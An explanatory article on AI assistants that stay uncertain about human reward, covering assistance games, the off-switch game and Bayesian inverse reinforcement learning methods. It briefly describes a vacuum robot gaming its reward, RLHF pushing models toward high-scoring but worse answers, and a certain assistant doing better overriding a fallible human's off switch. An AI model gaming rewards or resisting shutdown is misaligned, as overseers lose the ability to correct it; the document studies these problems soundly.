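# Why agents that stay uncertain about human reward have been hard to scale

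## What an assistant uncertain about human reward has to compute

An agent that is uncertain about human reward is an AI system that acts for a person without a complete statement of what the person wants. It assigns a probability to each thing the person might want, updates those probabilities as it observes the person, and accounts for its remaining uncertainty when choosing actions. Many papers call such an agent a robot, because roboticists did much of the early work. "Assistant" is a broader term that includes software that writes code or answers questions, as well as machines that move blocks.

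The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of goals from behaviour, in 1998. Two other researchers recast it as Bayesian inference in 2007, and Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley turned it into a two-player game in 2016. For some years, people in AI safety expected to rely on these methods. But by 2022 the field had settled on something much cruder, according to *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, a retrospective on an early paper about such agents, and the game-based designs had proved too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. Much of the difficulty lies in what the assistant has to compute.

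### Why leave the goal uncertain

Russell calls ordinary practice the standard model, in which people define an objective and the machine does the rest. In the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that this breaks down outside the laboratory because people can seldom write down their objectives completely and correctly. His textbook with Peter Norvig gives the example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for the amount of dirt it cleans up. The robot maximizes its reward by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up over and over.

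Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) bases the alternative on three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The second principle, that the agent is uncertain about its objective, matters when evidence about the true objective may still arrive. The best action now then depends on what the agent could learn later, so the agent can't simply average over the candidate objectives and pursue the average. Russell grants that averaging works when nothing can resolve the uncertainty. When something might, asking a question or taking a step that leaves other options open has a value that no fixed objective would give it.

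Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proved a version of this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). An assistant is considering an action worth an unknown amount U to a person. It can take the action at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks U could be positive or negative.

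The result depends on both of its assumptions. If the assistant is already certain of U, the person's verdict gives it no information and the gain falls to zero. If the assistant is certain and the person sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant does better to decide for itself than to wait. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon proved in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that when the person is only boundedly rational, the machine must explicitly model its uncertainty about the person's utility to remain under supervision. Such a model doesn't guarantee supervision, but the requirement rules out systems that output a single best guess.

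### Training against a single reward

Nearly all current training of language models optimizes a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model toward answers with high predicted scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score in the standard pipeline is one deterministic value. It comes with no measure of how far to trust it, so training can push the model toward answers that score higher but are no better.

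Developers avoid the problem where they can by replacing the learned scorer with a program, such as one that checks whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible, because such a program is inexpensive to run and isn't swayed by flattery. It also notes that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. For those tasks, developers now also use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model grades one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how these grades are then combined into a scalar reward, which again reduces what the user wants to a single number.

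Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF gives a model little reason to stay uncertain about a user's goal, because training it to get a high rating for a single reply discourages clarifying questions and hedged answers. Raters who like clarifying questions can still reward them, and a model will then learn to ask. But learning that questions score well is different from working out when the user's answer would change what the model does.

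Learning a reward from behaviour does not remove the problem if the output is still a point estimate, a single best guess without error bars. Google Maps and self-driving vehicles have used inverse reinforcement learning of this kind. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for wanting more than a point estimate: several reward functions usually explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data, and in practice the data are limited.

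### From behaviour to a belief

The formal vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning. The world is in some state s, an agent takes an action a, and a reward function gives that step a numerical score for how good it was. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, usually with later rewards discounted slightly.

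What the person wants enters through the reward parameters, written θ. They might be the identity of a goal, or a set of weights on speed, cost and safety. Θ is the set of all values that the designer allows. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means determining the reward function that an actor is optimising from measurements of the actor's behaviour. Its Bayesian form starts from a prior P(θ), the assistant's probabilities before any evidence, and turns it into a posterior, the probabilities after seeing data D, by Bayes' rule:

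P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(D | θ′) P(θ′), summing over every θ′ in Θ.

The term P(D | θ) is the human model. It states how likely a person who wants θ would be to behave in the observed way, and without one, behaviour is no evidence about wants at all. The standard choice is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; θ)).

The person is exponentially more likely to choose better actions, and the coefficient β sets how reliably they do so. They act at random when β = 0 and always pick a best action in the limit of large β. (*The Off-Switch Game* reverses the scale, so 0 means a rational person.) *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies this model on the grounds that, among all models of someone whose choices are on average within a fixed margin of the best, it makes the fewest other assumptions. The paper also treats comparing two options, shoving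 a robot arm to correct it and pressing the off switch as choices from a set of alternatives, so each can update the same belief about the reward.

The model is convenient, but real people make systematic errors that random noise does not describe. They are subject to framing effects and loss aversion, and they misjudge small probabilities. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues stress a deeper problem in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). Unless a designer first assumes something about human error, they cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a person is pursuing a goal or wants the opposite and is failing at it perfectly.

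### Two goals, worked through

Suppose a person is packing for either a ski trip or a beach trip, and the assistant gives each a probability of one half. At each step the person picks up either ski gear or beach gear. Gear that fits the trip has a Q-value of 1, and gear that doesn't has a Q-value of 0. The designer has set β = 2.

A person going skiing then takes ski gear with probability e² / (e² + 1), which is about 0.88, and beach gear with probability 0.12. For a person going to the beach the figures swap. The assistant sees one piece of ski gear go into the bag. By Bayes' rule the probability of a ski trip becomes

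(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

After a second piece of ski gear, the probability is 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²), or about 0.98. Each item that fits multiplies the odds by e², roughly 7.4, and a beach towel would divide them by the same factor.

The assistant can use its belief to decide whether to fetch the bulky equipment from the cellar at once or ask first. Fetching the right kind is worth 1, and fetching the wrong kind is worth −3. Asking guarantees the right kind, but the interruption subtracts 0.2, so asking is worth 0.8. If the assistant's belief in a ski trip is 0.88, fetching the skis at once is worth 0.88 − 3 × 0.12 = 0.52 on average, so it asks. If its belief is 0.98, fetching them at once is worth 0.92 on average, so it does that instead. A point estimate would be "ski trip" in both cases and would give the assistant no reason to treat them differently.

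The assistant's belief, and therefore whether it should ask, depends heavily on β. The first item raises the belief to only 0.62 when β = 0.5, so the assistant should ask, but to 0.99 when β = 5, so it should not. Yet standard methods treat β as a fixed parameter for the overall noisiness of human feedback, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes.

A high β does not always make behaviour informative, either. Suppose that sunglasses are the only sensible next item for the beach, while for skiing sunglasses and gloves are equally sensible. A perfectly rational person takes the sunglasses every time in the first case and half the time in the second, so seeing them taken raises the assistant's belief in a beach trip only from one half to two thirds. If the belief starts below one third, it stays below one half. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible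 Assistance in One Round*, prove that the belief cannot exceed this limit however rational the assistant takes the person to be. In their block-building example, an assistant that starts with too much confidence in the wrong shape will finish that shape whatever the person does next. To get past the limit, the person has to choose actions partly for what they reveal, and the assistant has to expect this. Ordinary IRL does not allow for that because it models the person as acting alone.

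### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, put the person and the robot in a shared environment. Most people now call this setup an assistance game, but it was first called CIRL, after the paper's title. The paper also clarified what an assistant should do with a reward it has inferred. A robot that watches someone on a typical morning can learn that the person wants coffee, but it should help the person get coffee rather than want coffee itself. Its objective should be the person's reward throughout, with learning as a means to it.

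Formally, an assistance game is a tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S is the set of world states. Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the assistant (R for robot). T gives the probability of the next state after both have acted. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, which both players receive in full. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. P₀ is the distribution of the starting state and θ. Both players know P₀, and the assistant uses it as its prior, but only the human observes θ. Because they share the same reward, both players gain when the human teaches and the assistant learns, so the designer doesn't need to program either behaviour as a separate goal.

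Critics have challenged this definition for assuming that the person knows θ and that a θ exists. The first assumption often fails because people find out what they like by trying it, and an assistant that allows for this must keep a probability distribution over the person's own beliefs about θ. *The Specification Trap* (2025) grants that assistance games improve on fixed targets, since they produce systems that defer to correction, but objects that uncertainty about which utility function a person has still assumes the person has one. If some human values are incommensurable, no element of Θ is the true one, but the posterior will still assign the elements of Θ a total probability of 1.

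Solving the game means finding a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes expected total reward. Designers often simplify this by fixing a human model πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), such as a Boltzmann-rational one, and looking for the assistant policy that maximizes expected total reward given that model. The human then becomes part of the assistant's environment, and the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a sequential decision problem for one agent in which part of the state is hidden.

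The conversion is short. The full state is the pair (s, θ), of which the assistant sees s and never θ. When the assistant takes action aᴿ, the human model supplies the human's action and T supplies the next state:

P(s′ | s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), summing over the human's actions aᴴ,

while θ stays as it was. The human's action doubles as an observation, and the assistant's belief b changes by the same rule as in the packing example:

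b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) b(θ).

Laidlaw and colleagues call the result an assistance POMDP and credit the equivalence to 2020 work by Rohin Shah and others. The assistant needs to remember only the current state and its belief. The simplification gives up mutual adjustment between the person and the assistant. If the fixed model describes a person who ignores the assistant, the assistant will interpret every action as if the person were not trying to teach it anything.

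### Three jobs and a test with people

The assistant first has to infer θ. This becomes hard because applying Bayes' rule means solving a separate planning problem for each candidate reward to get its Q-values, then summing over all of Θ. Jeon and colleagues say the exact calculation is often intractable, and much of the field has responded by approximating the posterior or keeping only the best-fitting reward.

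The assistant then has to plan using its belief about the reward. Its plan must cover every belief that future observations could produce, and each added candidate reward adds a dimension to the space of beliefs, so exact planning is feasible only for small problems.

Both calculations take the human model as an input, so the third job is to obtain a model good enough for both. This is hard because the model must predict how people will respond to an assistant that does not exist yet, using behaviour that reflects both what they want and the mistakes they make.

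Even with all this in place, someone still has to test whether the assistant helps people. This is hard because people's actions depend on what the assistant does, so recordings of past behaviour cannot replace live participants, and each new version needs more hours of testing with them.

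## A posterior from demonstrations: Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning from 2007 to 2026

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL) deals only with inferring θ. A person, whom most papers call the expert, demonstrates a task while the assistant only watches, and the method outputs a posterior over reward functions. The assistant doesn't have to plan under its uncertainty or predict how the person will respond to help. Even in this simplified setting, it took nineteen years for a method to learn such a posterior from video game pixels with demonstrations as its only evidence.

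### PolicyWalk

In their 2007 paper *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir gave each state of a small world its own unknown reward, so with N states θ is a list of N numbers. They assumed that the assistant knows how actions change the world, and that the expert tries to maximize total reward and follows a policy that doesn't change over time. They modeled the expert as Boltzmann-rational.

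The denominator in Bayes' rule is impractical to compute here, because it covers every possible list of N numbers. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing it by moving from one candidate reward to another, visiting each in proportion to its posterior probability. After enough moves, the visited rewards approximate the posterior. Each decision to move depends only on the ratio of two posterior probabilities, in which the denominator cancels out.

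Ramachandran and Amir called their sampler PolicyWalk. It lays a grid over the space of rewards and proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a random reward R and solve the whole decision problem for it, which gives the best policy and the Q-values.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward R̃ on the grid.
3. Compute the Q-values for R̃.
4. Score R̃ by multiplying its prior probability by the probability of the demonstrations under those Q-values.
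5. Move to R̃ with probability min(1, score of R̃ / score of R), and otherwise stay at R. Then return to step 2.

The third step takes the most computation, which PolicyWalk reduces. For a fixed policy, the Q-values are a linear function of the rewards and are fairly easy to update. The sampler first computes them under the old policy and checks whether any action is now better than the policy's current action. It solves the problem again only if one is, starting from the old policy, which usually needs little correction.

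Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. The experts were programs, including a reinforcement learner stopped shortly before it reached the best policy and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk recovered rewards closer to the true ones than the leading earlier algorithm did. On a 16-state problem, its samples closely matched the true distribution of rewards that could have produced the behaviour.

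They also proved that an assistant that only has to copy the expert's performance should act on the mean of the posterior. Russell grants that averaging is fine in this case because no further evidence will arrive. The spread of the posterior becomes useful when the assistant can request another demonstration or has to guard against the worst of the rewards that remain plausible.

### Samples multiplied by solves

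The running time of a sampler like PolicyWalk is roughly the number of proposals multiplied by the time it takes to compute Q-values for each one. Both grow with the number of states, N. For a uniform prior, Ramachandran and Amir proved that the number of proposals needed grows at most as N² log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. Ten times as many states can therefore require a hundred times as many proposals, each of which takes longer to evaluate.

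The sampler needs many proposals because random steps explore a high-dimensional space inefficiently. It usually rejects large jumps, because the new reward explains the demonstrations poorly, and usually accepts small ones, which barely change the reward. A random walk needs about 100 moves to drift ten grid steps. If each move changes the reward of a single state, a world with 1,000 states needs about 100,000 moves for all the rewards to drift that far, and the sampler has nothing close to a second independent sample until then.

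Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For a 3×3 grid, with nine rewards to infer, they drew a million samples from PolicyWalk because successive samples were so similar. On a 12×12 grid, PolicyWalk took 246 seconds per effective sample. An effective sample is a set of correlated samples that carries as much information as one independent draw. At that rate, a thousand effective samples take about 68 hours.

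In larger worlds, finding Q-values means training a neural network, which Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note can easily take hours. If each solve takes two hours, 5,000 proposals take more than a year, and a single chain has to work through them in order because each proposal starts from the last accepted reward. (Bayesian REX, a method that learns from people's comparisons of demonstrations, avoids these solves altogether.)

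Adding processors speeds up inference only to a limited extent. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, built a sampler for demonstrations that come from several experts with different rewards. It infers how many kinds of expert there are and which demonstrations came from each kind. On a 10×10 grid, each likelihood evaluation required 100 passes of Q-value updates. Dividing the demonstrations among eight processes cut the time for a short run from 41 seconds to under 9, a 4.79-fold speedup. Sixteen processes took longer than eight because the added coordination took more time than the extra processes saved.

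The faster runs also grouped the demonstrations less accurately. On a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance, the score fell from 0.80 with one process to 0.14 with eight and 0.04 with sixteen. Each process had adjusted the rewards slightly differently, and the merging step treated two versions of the same reward as different experts if they differed by more than a millionth. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose having a single process make all the reward updates, which should fix the merging but would not reduce the 100 passes.

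### Rewards that depend on features

Giving each state a separate reward also prevents generalization. An assistant that sees a driver slow down near one police car learns nothing about what the driver wants near the next one. Researchers usually addressed this by describing states with features, such as speed and distance to the nearest police car, and making the reward a weighted sum of them. But a weighted sum of speed and distance can't express that speeding is bad only near the police.

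*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. A formula called the kernel defines similarity. The algorithm learns the kernel along with the reward, so features that don't matter to the expert lose their influence.

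This flexibility requires more computation. The kernel's values for all pairs of n states fill an n × n matrix, which the algorithm has to rebuild and invert at every step of its optimization. The time to build the matrix grows with n², and the time to invert it grows with n³. For one of the test worlds, a 32×32 grid, each inversion would take around a billion operations with all 1,024 states, but about 8 million with 200. The algorithm therefore represents the reward by a small set of states, those in the demonstrations plus some random ones, and interpolates the rest. It still has to compute Q-values at each step.

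Although the method is probabilistic, it returns only the single most likely reward. A Gaussian process also provides a variance, which measures uncertainty about the reward in unfamiliar states, but the algorithm uses only the mean. Levine and colleagues suggested that later versions could use the variance to drive conservatively or to show the expert where more demonstrations were needed.

Unlike most work in this line, the paper included demonstrations by people, who drove in a simple highway simulator. The method learned about as well from them as from synthetic drivers, some evidence that its model of imperfect behaviour was reasonable. However, the people were following a rule fixed in advance, which was to go as fast as possible, but no more than twice the speed of traffic when within two car-lengths of the police. The experiment therefore tested whether the method could cope with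 clumsy driving towards a goal the researchers already knew.

### A human model that itself requires planning

The Boltzmann model has its own denominator, the sum of exp(βQ) over the actions the person could have taken. With four actions, this sum is trivial to compute once the Q-values are available, but it becomes a serious obstacle when the person chooses from a vast set.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function an engineer writes, called the proxy, as evidence about what she wants. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot and tests it on maps of dirt and grass. She never thinks of lava, so the function includes no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the function literally may later drive through lava. Any penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the proxy provides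 no evidence about lava and the robot should remain uncertain about it.

Let w be the true reward weights and w̃ the weights that the engineer wrote. Let φ(w̃) be the features of the behaviour that w̃ produces on the training map, such as how much time the robot spends on grass. The human model is

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β w·φ(w̃)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(β w·φ(w′)), summing over every w′ that she could have written.

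Finding φ(w′) means solving a planning problem, and computing Z(w) means solving one for every possible proxy. With ten features and five possible weights for each, there are almost ten million proxies. MCMC doesn't avoid this computation, because Z depends on w and so doesn't cancel when the sampler compares two candidates. Statisticians call such a problem doubly intractable because the denominator of Bayes' rule and the likelihood each contain an intractable sum.

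Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of proxies. The other runs ordinary IRL as if the engineer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour her proxy produces, with a larger β when her reward design is assumed to be more reliable. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) reduces the computation by planning once for each proxy and reusing the resulting trajectories for every candidate true reward. It also asks the designer to choose from a short list of proxies, so the sum has few terms. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), in which designers write a separate proxy for each environment, also calls the normalizing constant intractable unless the set of proxies is small and finite.

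The problem also arises with ordinary demonstrations when a person can move in infinitely many ways. According to *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023), earlier work on Bayesian IRL in continuous spaces had ignored the normalizing constant, estimated it from samples, or replaced it with the reward of the best trajectory. A poor substitute distorts both the model of the human and the reward inferred from it.

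In the lava experiments, the robot drew samples from its posterior and planned for the worst reward among them. It usually stayed off the lava, while a robot that treated the proxy as the true reward often drove across it. The same caution would keep it away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. The worlds were small grids with simulated engineers, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that the bottleneck was having to solve planning problems explicitly.

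### From Q-values back to rewards

All these methods start from a reward and compute Q-values, which is the hard direction. The Bellman equation, which links the value of an action to the values of the actions that can follow it, makes the reverse easy:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′), where the sum is over next states s′ and the maximum is over actions a′.

If an action has a Q-value of 8, the best Q-value in the state it leads to is 10, and γ is 0.9, then the immediate reward must be 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. Computing the Q-value from the reward takes much longer, because the Q-value depends on the best Q-value in the next state, which depends on the state after that, and so on. The standard procedure starts with a guess and repeatedly updates all the states. At this γ, each pass may remove as little as a tenth of the remaining error, so reducing the error a hundredfold can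 take 44 passes.

ValueWalk, the sampler that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, proposes Q-values first and then computes the matching reward with one Bellman step. It calculates the probability of the demonstrations directly from the Q-values and the prior probability from the reward. These calculations are also differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior to find distant candidates that are still plausible.

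To separate the effects of the two improvements, the researchers also ran PolicyWalk with the Hamiltonian sampler. The table shows how many seconds each method needed per effective sample.

| Method | 9 cells | 36 cells | 144 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian sampling | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, better proposals made PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and working from Q-values gave a further 24-fold speedup. The researchers compared the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk on the smallest grid and found them statistically indistinguishable.

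ValueWalk could also handle worlds with continuous states, including Lunar Lander, a simulation in which eight numbers describe a spacecraft that has to land gently. But training on such tasks took between 2 and 19 hours. ValueWalk had removed the repeated solves, so MCMC was now the slow part. Bajgar and colleagues recommended ValueWalk partly as a reference for checking faster methods.

### Why unlimited data leave many rewards standing

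Even a perfect sampler with unlimited demonstrations wouldn't narrow the posterior to one reward. In ValueWalk's 3×3 test, the expert headed for a corner where the episode ended. The true reward there was 10, but the posterior also included mildly negative values, because an expert would head there to end the episode if the rewards elsewhere were worse.

The Bellman step shows how general the problem is. Suppose that the Boltzmann model is exactly right and that the assistant knows β and has watched long enough to learn the probability of every action in every state. Those probabilities reveal the differences between the Q-values within a state and nothing more, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the person's choices unchanged. Choose any number c(s) for each state and add it to every Q-value there. The corresponding reward is

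R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + c(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) c(s′), summing over next states s′.

R′ differs from R but produces the same behaviour. In a world with 64 states and five actions, where the reward may depend on both, 320 numbers specify the reward, and 64 of them remain undetermined however long the assistant watches. If the assistant doesn't know β either, doubling all the rewards and halving β also leaves the behaviour unchanged. A designer can remove much of this ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, but the behaviour doesn't confirm that assumption.

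Demonstrations cannot show how an expert values things that are absent from the environment. One grid in Katupilla and Lakshminath's experiments contained no blue objects, so an expert programmed to seek blue and avoid red only avoided red. With three kinds of expert, their sampler found the right number of groups, but its grouping score was only 0.58 because the experts' behaviour overlapped.

As long as the world stays the same, the assistant can ignore the difference between R and R′, since the same policy is best for both. If actions begin to have different consequences, the best policy for R can differ from the best policy for R′. The demonstrations don't favour either, so the assistant's relative belief in R and R′ comes entirely from the prior.

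### AVRIL: a fast posterior tied to one set of Q-values

Variational inference replaces MCMC's long sampling run with an optimization problem. The researcher picks a family of simple distributions and adjusts its parameters to match the posterior as closely as possible. Chan and van der Schaar applied this to Bayesian IRL in 2021 with a method called AVRIL.

AVRIL trains two neural networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each situation, and the other outputs Q-values. Training makes the demonstrations likely under the Q-values and keeps the reward distribution near the prior. It also penalizes disagreement between the reward distribution and the reward that the Q-values imply through the Bellman equation. AVRIL doesn't have to solve anything repeatedly, and it finished in one to five minutes on the control tasks that took ValueWalk hours. Chan and van der Schaar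 also ran it on real medical data, where nobody can try half-trained policies on patients.

AVRIL takes a shortcut by keeping only one estimate of the Q-values. Each reward function has its own Q-values, so a single set can't represent a distribution of rewards, and Chan and van der Schaar themselves called the step "theoretically suspect". In practice, the shortcut makes the posterior overconfident. In ValueWalk's 3×3 test, AVRIL's distributions for some cells were about four times too narrow and gave almost no probability to the true rewards of the goal and the obstacle.

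In a later test on a similar grid, the width of the distributions depended heavily on the weight of the disagreement penalty. With the same demonstrations, raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 shrank the distributions for eight of the nine cells almost to single points, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially brought back the prior. The width therefore mostly reflected a setting that the researcher had to choose.

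### QVIRL: uncertainty about the Q-values themselves

Bajgar and colleagues combined the two ideas in August 2026. Their method, QVIRL, uses variational inference like AVRIL but keeps a distribution over Q-values and derives the rewards from it. The distribution is Gaussian, with correlations between the Q-values of different actions and states. The correlations matter because we can't tell from demonstrations whether all the Q-values in a state have shifted up or down together. Treating the Q-values as independent would misrepresent this uncertainty.

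QVIRL uses three approximations to avoid drawing thousands of samples at each training step. The Bellman step uses the highest Q-value in the next state, but the maximum of several Gaussian quantities isn't Gaussian. QVIRL therefore uses a technique from 1961 that takes the maximum of two Q-values, replaces it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, and repeats this with each remaining action's Q-value. The reward then also has a Gaussian distribution, and a formula gives its mean and variance.

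The likelihood averages the Boltzmann probabilities over all the Q-values that the assistant considers possible, and this integral has no known exact solution. QVIRL approximates it by shrinking the gap between two actions' mean Q-values, with more shrinkage when the gap is more uncertain. In the packing example, a gap of 1 and β = 2 gave the fitting item a probability of 0.88. If that gap were the mean of a distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the approximation would give 0.70.

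Training also has to limit how far the reward distribution moves from the prior, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On a small grid, a formula gives this divergence over every state at once. A continuous world has too many states for that, so QVIRL computes the divergence on batches of examples from the demonstrations and, where possible, from other exploration. Bayes' rule no longer determines how much weight the prior gets relative to the demonstrations, so the researcher has to set it.

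The main test of the posterior used 100 random 8×8 grids. On each grid, the expert gave five demonstrations of at most five steps, which left at least 39 of the 64 cells unvisited. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it for 90.1% of cells and ValueWalk's for 88.8%. AVRIL's contained it for only 52.1%, even though the researchers had tuned AVRIL's penalty weight on separate grids.

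This result shows that AVRIL is overconfident, but it is weaker evidence for QVIRL than it looks. The true rewards came from the same distribution as the prior, so a method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have scored about 90%. The policies are better evidence that QVIRL learned from the demonstrations. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible, acting on QVIRL's mean reward scored 71, compared with 75 for ValueWalk and −22 for AVRIL. QVIRL was less accurate about extreme possibilities. In the worst tenth of cases, as judged by ValueWalk's samples, a cautious policy built from QVIRL's posterior scored 50, compared with 62 for one built from ValueWalk's posterior.

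QVIRL's uncertainty estimates were also good enough to use for choosing which demonstrations to request. On the grids, when each method could pick the starting points for up to 30 further demonstrations, QVIRL improved almost as quickly as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. In Lunar Lander, where ValueWalk would have been too slow, QVIRL's requests were much more useful than random ones.

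The researchers then trained QVIRL on raw pixels from two Atari games, with 20 demonstrations for each. They compared it with IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that keeps only a point estimate of the Q-values. QVIRL averaged 19.7 points in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, while IQ-Learn averaged 20.0 and 740. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on a single graphics processor. For these games, at least, keeping a posterior lowered scores only slightly and added little training time.

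The Atari demonstrations came from a network that already played each game well, not from people. The researchers had it choose actions by the Boltzmann rule, which QVIRL also assumes. In their other experiments, they also gave QVIRL the exact β that had generated the demonstrations. When they tested wrong values of β on small grids, it was generally safer to assume an expert slightly less reliable than the real one, especially with few demonstrations. None of these experiments covered the systematic errors that no value of β describes.

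Two Atari games are a small sample, and each needed a prior built by hand. For each game, the researchers chose different weights for image patches, motion and overall layout in judging whether two screens should have similar rewards. They reported no coverage test for Atari and had no ValueWalk posterior to compare with, so the evidence that QVIRL's error bars are accurate comes from small grids.

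### What reached deployment

IRL has reached a very large scale, but with a point estimate of the reward. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) used the trips of people navigating with the app to learn what makes a route attractive. The model's 200 million states were stretches of road, and its actions were the turns between them. The learned reward improved route accuracy over the existing method by 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers. In the worldwide test for cars, exact route matches rose from about 43% to 50% of trips.

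Planning still took the most computation, but road networks offer unusually good ways to reduce it. A turn always leads to the same place, so Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can quickly find the best route under any given reward. The researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each in parallel. Modeling a driver who sometimes chooses imperfectly takes more computation, so they did this for only a limited number of steps and assumed the best route from there on. With a limit of one step, this reduces to Ramachandran and Amir's human model from 2007. After training, the system can compute and store the reward of each stretch of road once, so it only has to run a fast search when someone asks for directions.

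Sampling a posterior would require thousands of candidate rewards for the same network. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* compared most of its variants on a smaller set of cities because training even one worldwide model took so much computation. Route recommendation also needs error bars less than many tasks do, since trips are plentiful and a driver can ignore a bad suggestion. The paper acknowledges that different rewards can produce the same routes, and notes that methods like its own add constraints to select one. The stored result is a single number for each stretch of road, with no indication of where the trips left the reward uncertain.

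## A posterior from comparisons: Bayesian REX and uncertain reward models for language models

Most of the computing time in Bayesian IRL goes into Q-values, because a demonstration shows a person partway through a task. If a person instead picks the better of two finished attempts, the assistant can use that choice as evidence without planning. It adds up the reward each attempt would earn under a candidate reward function and compares the totals.

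The usual human model for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. For two attempts τ₁ and τ₂,

P(person prefers τ₂ | θ) = exp(β R(τ₂; θ)) / [exp(β R(τ₁; θ)) + exp(β R(τ₂; θ))],

where R(τ; θ) is the total reward over an attempt. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and with total rewards in place of Q-values. The denominator has two terms however complicated the task is. The assistant still has to plan before it can act on what it has learned, but it can do so once at the end instead of once for every candidate reward.

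### Bayesian REX

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian REX, a method built on this likelihood. The researchers tested it on five Atari games, using 12 recorded attempts at each by partly trained reinforcement learners. They ranked the recordings by game score, so the main experiments used no human judgements. Twelve ranked recordings give 66 pairs per game.

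Comparisons removed the planning, but a second cost remained. If the reward is a deep network that reads pixels, every MCMC proposal changes the network, and all 12 recordings have to go through it again. Bayesian REX avoids this by sampling only the last layer:

1. Train a network to compress four consecutive frames into 64 numbers, the features φ(s). Its training tasks include predicting the player's action, judging how far apart in time two frames are, reconstructing the image, and predicting which of two clips ranks higher.
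2. Freeze the network and define the reward as a weighted sum of the features, w·φ(s).
3. Add up the features over each recording and store the 12 totals.
4. Sample the weights w with MCMC, scoring each proposal from the stored totals.

Step 4 takes about 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications per proposal. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues estimated that a single sample from standard Bayesian IRL on the same games takes more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor.

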